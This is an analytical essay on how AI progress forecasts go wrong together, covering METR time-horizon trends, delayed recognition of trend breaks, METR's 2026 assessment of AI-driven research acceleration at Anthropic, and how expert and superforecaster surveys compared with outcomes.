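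Some forecasters already allow for a constant gap. Lifland and Jurkovic added time for large codebases and vague instructions, and others require a very long benchmark horizon because they expect real work to be harder. Adding another 20 months to such a forecast would count the gap twice. A threshold can allow for a growing gap only if the forecaster also estimates how fast it grows.

OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging about the slope at lower success rates. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success follows METR's logistic curve with a β of 1, the 50% horizon is proportional to the odds of success at a given task length. Those odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, so the horizon grew 2.9-fold in seven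 months, doubling about every 4.6 months, which is close to METR's trend.

This calculation is rough, since researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, or learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Naam's comparison uses 80% success and starts in June, so the two results could both be right. If so, the agents are improving at multi-hour tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on short ones. The October figure puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work at around two and a half hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon in Naam's comparison. The first version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports only about a fivefold difference between the two horizons. The gap between benchmark and company data is therefore likely to look larger at 80% than at 50%.

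In an addendum, Naam addresses readers' objections that some company tasks may be impossible, that the ECI may be a poor measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

Impossible tasks could explain part of the difference between the two success rates. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, perhaps because it lacks access to a system it needs. The agent must then complete 94% of the possible tasks to complete 80% of them all. With a β of 1, this makes the 80% horizon four times shorter and the 50% horizon only 30% shorter. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no improvement in ability would give the agent an 80% horizon. However, a constant share below a fifth would not slow the horizon's growth, so impossible tasks explain the size of Naam's gap better than its widening.

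The objection to the ECI is reasonable because converting the index into METR's units adds error. The 26.7-hour estimate is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered measurements on Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable. But a conversion error would have to be very large to close a 33-fold or 41-fold gap alone.

Anthropic's lead could help explain why the ratios for the best models available are about four times those for OpenAI's and Google's own models. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with estimates for its own models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found faster progress on Anthropic's internal index, though the cause of the speedup remained uncertain. That index also consists of benchmark scores, so Naam's criticism applies to it too. Better evidence may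 exist, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

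## What happens to forecasts when a shared trend bends

Even a perfectly measured trend can change. When the growth rate of a series changes permanently, everyone who extends the old rate becomes wrong at the same time, and they may need more than a year of new data to be sure the rate has changed.

### Why forecasters recognise breaks late

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI agents has doubled every seven months for years and now starts to double every four. Six new models come out at equal intervals over the next twelve months. Their measured horizons typically miss the new trend line by a factor of 1.5, partly from measurement error and partly because some releases are stronger than others. A forecaster who fits a line to these six points on a logarithmic scale gets a slope with a standard error of

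σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the typical distance of a point from the line, in doublings, and tᵢ − t̄ is the number of months between a model's release date and the average release date. Here σ is 0.58 and the square root is about 10, so the standard error is 0.058 doublings a month. Even if the fitted slope happened to be exactly right, its 95% interval would allow any doubling time from 2.7 to 7.4 months, which includes the old rate. With nine models over 18 months, the interval narrows to between 3.2 and 5.4 months and finally excludes it.

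Real forecasters have a harder task because they don't know when the break began. Someone who tries many starting dates will sometimes find an apparent break in a steady trend, so they need stronger evidence. A one-off jump is also easy to mistake for a steeper slope. Two unusually good models in a row could reflect either one, and forecasters can't tell which until they see later releases.

Until then, a forecaster who gives each rate a 50% chance and wants to minimize expected squared error on a logarithmic scale should use the growth rate halfway between them. Other forecasters with the same data will make a similar compromise without consulting one another.

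### Eighteen months after a break

The old rate is one seventh of a doubling a month, and the new rate is one quarter. Their average is 0.196 doublings a month, or a doubling time of 5.1 months. The table compares the three rates over the 18 months after the break, when the true doubling time is four months.

| Rate the forecaster uses | Doubling time | Predicted growth in 18 months | When the series actually reaches that level |
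|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7 months | 6-fold | After 10 months |
| Halfway | 5.1 months | 12-fold | After 14 months |
| New | 4 months | 23-fold | After 18 months |

Suppose ten forecasters all mix the two rates, giving the new one a weight between 30% and 70%. Their predictions range from 9-fold to 15-fold growth, with a median of about 12. The series grows 23-fold, so even the highest forecast is a third too low. The median is too low by a factor of two, although the highest forecast is less than twice the lowest.

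If the fast points had been a fluke and the old rate had continued, the series would have grown only 6-fold and all ten forecasts would have been too high. The compromise limits how wrong any member can be, but it makes all ten err in the same direction whichever rate is right. If the two rates are equally likely, the correlation between two members' errors is about 0.95, and the ten forecasts count as barely more than one under the formula for the effective number of forecasts.

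The forecasters will also revise in the same direction repeatedly, because each new model exceeds their expectations and they move only a little further towards the new rate each time. If a break has really happened, even people who weigh the evidence correctly will make a run of upward revisions. The run looks like stubbornness in hindsight, but it counts against the forecasters only if they moved less than the data justified.

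### The speed-up that began in 2024

In March 2025, METR first suggested that progress might have sped up the year before, with time horizons doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this suggestion rested on only six data points. In August 2025, Greenblatt judged that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. He had thought there were good arguments for a much larger acceleration, with horizons reaching eight hours by then, but he saw no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

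By April 2026, about 19 months after the first reasoning models, the case for a break was strong. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, including the ECI and METR's 50% horizon. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that overfit the past data. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

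Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not targeted in their recent training. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break might not be visible. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they are weaker as independent evidence of a general speed-up.

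In early 2026, the choice of success rate could change whether the trend seemed to be bending up or down. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter saw fast growth in the 80% horizons up to OpenAI's o3 model, then a return to the earlier slope. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown. Another commenter reported that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates.

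Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the slower one. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

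Besides mixing the two trends, Todd treated each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step, although steady progress can raise a low score from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved. His errors were not all in the same direction. His prediction of a six-hour 80% horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, and his revenue forecast may prove too high.

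Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was the same kind of compromise. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The faster trend, a doubling every four months from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, would have taken the horizon past 45 hours by the end of 2026, above the range she considered 60% likely.

The February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent with Cotra's forecast, but it meant that the horizon would need to double only once more in ten months to reach her median. The estimate was so uncertain that it could hardly distinguish the old trend from the new one by itself. Cotra gave more weight to the tasks themselves. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest ones at least once, and agents elsewhere had built large programs from precise specifications. She raised her guess for the end of the year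 to more than 100 hours, which is longer than either trend had implied in January.

Until April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which also lay between the old rate and the new one. The AI Futures Project explained that they cut it to 4 and 4.5 months partly because newly tested models had kept to the fast pace and partly because they had re-examined the existing data points. Over 18 months, a doubling time of 5.5 months implies about 10-fold growth, compared with 16-fold at 4.5 months and 23-fold at 4. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year takes eleven doublings, so shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by more than 16 months.

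These forecasters noticed the break early but discounted it because the data were thin, so they all forecast too low. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* accepted that the faster rate was real but also forecast a return to the slower trend, with a slowdown during 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. METR's November update put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and showed no slowdown so far.

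### What economists' forecasts do before a recession

Economists have had many more chances to practise forecasting through changes in trend. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts of economic growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally realised that a recession year would be different from other years, and they revised their forecasts faster as the year went on. But they missed the size of the downturn by a wide margin until the year was almost over. They also missed strong booms.

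Forecasts from governments and international bodies were almost identical to those from the private sector, so someone who checked one against the other before a recession would have been misled by their agreement. The AI forecasts after 2024 were similar in that different people gave the new data similar weights.

The comparison with recession forecasting has limits. Most recessions end within a year or two and growth then recovers, so an economist who expects a return to normal growth is usually right eventually. An AI forecaster who expects the old trend to return after a lasting break gets further from the truth every month. Economists can also use dozens of past recessions to judge how fast to revise their forecasts, while the time-horizon series goes back only to 2019 and contains one well-established change of pace.

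### If growth in compute slows

A slowdown would make forecasts too high instead of too low. If the doubling time returned to seven months, forecasters who still assumed four would predict 23-fold growth over 18 months and see 6-fold. A group that compromised between the two rates would be too high by a factor of two.

Compute is the most obvious place for a slowdown to begin. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies would have to spend trillions of dollars to keep scaling up after 2030. The effect of a slowdown depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The next table starts from Kwa's rates of 2.6 for compute and 5 for software, and shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take. "Half as fast" means that each doubling takes twice as long.

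| Scenario | Compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Wait for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.6 times | 5 times | 13 times | 2.7 years |
| Compute grows half as fast | 1.6 times | 5 times | 8 times | 3.3 years |
| Compute and software both grow half as fast | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 3.6 times | 5.4 years |

If software progress is unaffected, the compute slowdown causes a delay of about seven months. If software progress slows too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, the delay doubles. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take this more pessimistic view in their 2025 paper on compute slowdowns. Forecasters who disagree about a slowdown may therefore agree on how many chips companies will buy and disagree only on how much research can be done with fewer chips.

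The last scenario would slow several series at once, and every forecast that extends them would predict dates that are too early. Growth in the ECI would fall from about 15 points a year to 7.5. If time horizons kept their present relation to effective compute, their doubling time would rise from four months to eight. Revenue would grow about threefold a year instead of tenfold.

Compute and time horizons both used to grow by three to four times a year, according to work by Whitfill and colleagues cited in *METR Time Horizons*. In 2024 and 2025, horizon growth sped up to about ten times a year while compute kept to its earlier pace. The essay concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had believed, because companies can find new methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that use only a fraction of their training compute. If so, a slowdown in chip purchases might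 slow progress less than the older relationship suggests.

The gains from those methods can run out too. Companies could quickly increase the compute they used for reinforcement learning while the amount was small, but once it takes up much of a company's budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. This was the essay's main reason for expecting a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Toby Ord has argued that recent gains came mostly from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which would also imply a return to the earlier pace. Greenblatt has disputed Ord's argument.

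If growth returned to the old rate, the gains already made would remain. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years produces 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the seven-month rate, and leaves horizons about ten times longer. Reaching the same level at the old rate would have taken another two years. A forecaster who responds to a slowdown by going back to the old trend line, rather than continuing from the present level at the old slope, will predict horizons about ten times too short.

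The possibility of a slowdown also gives a forecast two peaks. AGI could arrive while companies are still scaling up quickly, or only after many years of smaller gains in chips and algorithms. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in three years and a 50% chance of arriving in ten, the average is 6.5 years, which the forecaster thinks is unlikely. If everyone in a group reasons this way, their average will look like a moderate consensus around a time when few of them expect AGI to arrive.

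Forecasters may at least see a compute slowdown coming, since data centres take a long time to plan and build. Kwa's model already includes slower growth in compute from 2029. But the expected slowdown is also a shared assumption, and if companies keep finding the money to sustain growth, the forecasters who rely on it will all predict dates that are too late.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

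On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of another speed-up, on top of the one that began in 2024. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

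*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thought other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

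The size of the speed-up was much less certain than its existence. Lorica reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump, at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change of pace before or after. He thinks the results for unreleased models rule that reading out. Outsiders therefore had the usual difficulty telling a single jump from a lasting change of pace, and the data that would settle the question came from inside one company.

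Outsiders also could not check the most important evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of it, so they had to trust METR's reading of the redacted material. METR disclosed that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so seeing the full report would not have removed the doubt.

### The revisions that followed

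The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculated what a doubled pace would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. If training compute stays on trend, software progress must more than double its pace for effective compute to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. At Kwa's rates, effective compute would grow 169-fold a year instead of 13-fold. If training compute still grows 2.6-fold, software must improve 65-fold a year instead of 5-fold, which is 2.6 times the pace on the same scale. Cotra used a range of two to three times the pace.

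She then assumed that researchers' labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to software progress. In the simple model she chose, if compute for experiments stays on trend, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, which gives a factor of four to nine. She raised this to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She found the result surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls.

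In their revision, published on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been around the end of 2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had reported little change in the group's dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, the group had moved its forecast for that milestone to 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

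One method Lifland and colleagues used was to keep the existing AI Futures Model but discard every simulated future that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of about 1.2-fold in May, the median date moved later, because growth between the two months was slower than in most of the futures they had kept. Forecasters were again relying on a few noisy points. Earlier they had too few models to measure a growth rate, and now they were using two estimates, six months apart, to judge how fast the growth rate was rising.

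Tom Davidson, whose earlier model the AI Futures Project had built on, responded two days later in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating even without more compute. He argued that a twofold speed-up was evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold research back, but that a shortage could still do so later.

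### Sound updating or dependence on one source

When several forecasters move in the same direction after an important report, they are not necessarily copying one another. If METR was right, those who had expected much slower progress should have revised their forecasts, though it is hard to judge by how much.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more. An assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should now believe in it with a probability of

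0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the probability is about 63%. A forecaster who keeps only the simulated futures that match the report treats it as 100%. Lifland and colleagues were more careful in their overall forecasts, which combined the filtered model with simpler extrapolations and other evidence. They also said plainly that their conclusions depended on METR being right. Still, a reader who can't see the redacted evidence has little basis for choosing between false-alarm rates of 2% and 10%.

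In a post on 9 November, Mowshowitz objected that the report should not have surprised anyone so much. He noted that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5, and that it had estimated about 1.7 times in a similar document for one of its Haiku models. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz told those now making large revisions, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago."

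The arithmetic partly supports him. A forecaster who had already raised the probability from 4% to 20% because of the company's statements would reach 67% after METR's report, even with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But it was reasonable to be cautious about a company's account of its own progress, especially before a sale of shares, and an outside check is worth waiting for. The check was also less independent of the earlier figures than it appears. The estimates of 1.7 and later 1.9 both came from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, with more unreleased models added for the second. If that index exaggerates recent gains, both estimates are too high.

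Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far. He thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and warned against plans that would fail if it took longer. His two complaints are compatible because people who discount a break for months and then accept it all at once can be too slow at first and too fast afterwards. If they respond to the same report, they will make the same mistakes at the same time.

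The economist Karthik Tadepalli found an error that several forecasters may have shared. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he had second thoughts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of faster progress, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's calculation and Cotra's had both assumed that experimental compute stayed on trend. He thought this unlikely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would alone speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

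Both calculations also used the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported with emoji reactions in polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that even a 7-fold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, and he doubted its staff would accept that. OpenAI had asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted that answer into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

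That figure is probably too low for this purpose, because OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expected the true speed-up to be higher. Even so, the range from 1.3 to 12 shows that the match between Cotra's calculation and the polls proves little. If more experimental compute caused part of the acceleration, her calculation overstates how much AI must be helping researchers, and the polls would have to be too high by a similar amount for the two to agree. That is quite possible when people roughly estimate their own productivity.

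The forecasters were also in touch with one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling. She also thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, four days before they published their own revision. Lifland and his co-authors used a simple model by Davidson as one of their methods, and Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI had automated as another. They were all open about this, and comments from knowledgeable colleagues usually improve a piece of work. But a reader who saw Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Davidson all revise their forecasts within a week had seen several interpretations of one assessment of one company.

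Their interpretations still had some value. Davidson and Tadepalli both separated the arrival of automated research from what would happen afterwards. Tadepalli argued that METR's report contained no evidence about the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else. A forecaster who had expected that step to be slow, because data from other fields are hard to collect, could accept all of METR's findings without changing that part of the forecast.

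## Whether the errors of AI forecasters have moved together

Since 2022, several surveys have collected forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known. Most of the groups surveyed underestimated AI progress, so their errors had the same sign, but this alone does not show that the errors came from a shared trend line.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose ten people, working separately and from different data, forecast next year's top score on a benchmark, and their answers fall between 35% and 45%. A new training method then raises the score to 70%, so all ten forecasts are too low by 25 to 35 points. This surprise counts as shared error in the variance formula. Averaging the forecasts can't remove it, and using more varied data wouldn't have helped either. A reader who sees only ten low forecasts can't distinguish this case from one in which all ten people extended the same faulty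 trend line.

Over many unrelated questions, such surprises should make forecasts sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while a flawed data series or a shared habit of thought should keep pushing them in one direction. But questions about AI are rarely unrelated. One new model can raise the top scores in mathematics, coding and reading in the same month, so five forecasts that prove too low in a year may all be due to the same surprise.

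Comparing groups of forecasters is more informative. If METR's chart caused the errors, forecasters who used it should have missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and those who ignored it should have missed differently. Forecasts and their errors should also have become more alike after METR published the chart in March 2025. If forecasters instead share a reluctance to predict fast growth, they should have made similar errors before the chart existed, and those whose forecasts fell furthest below the trend should have missed by the most.

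### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, more than two years before METR's chart. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results AI achieved.

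| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four results are related. This comparison treats each column as one person's forecasts. If the results were unrelated, the experts' figures imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. If all four depended on one thing, such as how fast language models improved, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 8.6% for the experts or 2.3% for the superforecasters. The results probably had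 much in common, so a single, fairly unlikely surprise may explain the experts' errors.

The same people made the opposite error about climate technology, which they expected to advance much faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The total was 0.01 million. If caution explains their AI forecasts, it was caution about AI in particular.

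The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends. The algorithm had an advantage because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Still, these results offer little evidence that relying on trends misled the forecasters.

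### Forecasts from just before the chart

In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven.

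Another group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most respondents were early in their careers, and the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, so the group had more in common than a random sample of experts would.

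| Quantity | Value given or known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
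| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were about equally accurate. The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, had little to do with a shared extrapolation. Epoch AI concluded from the reasons a few dozen respondents gave that the causes included a failure to extend the existing trend and a belief that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because high scores might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

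The revenue question is a better example of a shared input that was wrong. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many of the 33 people who explained their forecasts seemed to assume that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would be about $22 billion. If people reasoned by multiplying the starting figure, the outdated number explains about half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and underestimating growth explains the rest.

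### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best source of forecasts since March 2025 is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. The experts were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. For most quantities, participants give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their forecasts and can win prizes for accuracy.

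Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
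| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% when the survey began, and only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030. AI passed 90% more than four years before that date.

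The coding result rests on less evidence than it appears to. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* attributes the 33% score to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Todd gives a top score of 53% by the end of 2025. A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five and Todd's figure would mean eight. The median forecast was equivalent to about two problems. The experts were too low by either count, but with so small a set, a difference of a few problems changes the percentage a lot.

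Overall, Todd concluded that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. This matches the 2022 tournament, but the panel's results are less consistent. Superforecasters on the panel usually expected slightly less progress than the experts, but their median for the 80% time horizon was slightly higher, and they expected AI to reach longer horizons sooner.

### Did the panel extend METR's line?

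The time-horizon questions are the most direct test, because panelists were forecasting METR's own measurement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. To reach that, the horizon would have to double about every seven months from the opening date, which is METR's original long-run rate. Doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours.

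The panel's longer forecasts don't fit an extension of METR's old trend. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. AI would reach 8 hours around September 2027 if each doubling took seven months, and around February 2027 if each took four. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take more than two years to double again. The medians may come from different people, but a group that mainly relied on METR's trend would not have produced them.

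On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result nearly reached the survey's median forecasts for the end of the year. It may have influenced some late answers, so respondents may not all have had the same information.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were also much later than those of the forecasters who rely most on METR's chart. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. These dates are about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated research, though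 the definitions differ.

Panelists' written reasons show which inputs they shared. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), those who were optimistic that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind, results from the Mathematical Olympiad and progress on FrontierMath. Sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. The report's account of these reasons does not mention METR's chart. The experts' median probability was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Some low answers reflected the prize's waiting period of at least two years, so they were partly forecasts of when the Clay Mathematics Institute would recognise a solution.

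Many panelists started their forecasts of AI's electricity use from the same published projections, including those of Boston Consulting Group and Bloomberg. The survey also provided several estimates, including Epoch AI's suggestion that AI could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030. The median forecast for that year was 7% among experts and 6% among superforecasters. Because the two groups relied largely on the same sources, their agreement adds little evidence for either forecast.

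The survey probably gave participants a wrong starting figure. The organisers told them that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours, but Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version of the source implied about 4.1% for November 2024. According to Todd, most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. If all these figures measure the same thing, panelists expected AI use to double, but it grew only 1.4-fold. Their forecasts were still too low because the survey had given everyone a starting point less than half the later estimate.

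### Whether forecasts have moved closer together

Panelists still disagreed widely. Across the questions that asked for a range, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their combined forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49%. For AI-assisted working hours, the share due to disagreement rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. The experts probably expected different growth rates, since if they had agreed on the rate, they would have had no obvious reason to disagree proportionately more about the later date.

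Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry gave similar median forecasts. Taking the median of about 70 people removes most of their individual errors, so the four medians could be similar even if all the groups shared a large error.

Some views did move closer together. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 that of a century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, after seeing the same year of AI progress, 15% of returning participants raised their ratings by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more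 than one point.

The panel began after METR published its chart, so it can't show whether the chart brought forecasts closer together. Six forecasters at the AI Futures Project agreed more closely in November 2026, but they work together and the change followed a single METR assessment, so it is poor evidence about the wider field.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, developments that the scenario placed a year after its publication would take 16 months.

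The grade also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% in February, but counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were grading their own work, but they preferred the lower range, which made that work look less accurate.

The 80% time horizon had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. It had advanced at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Someone who relied on the model's trajectory would therefore have been close, while anyone who copied the graph would have predicted too fast an advance.

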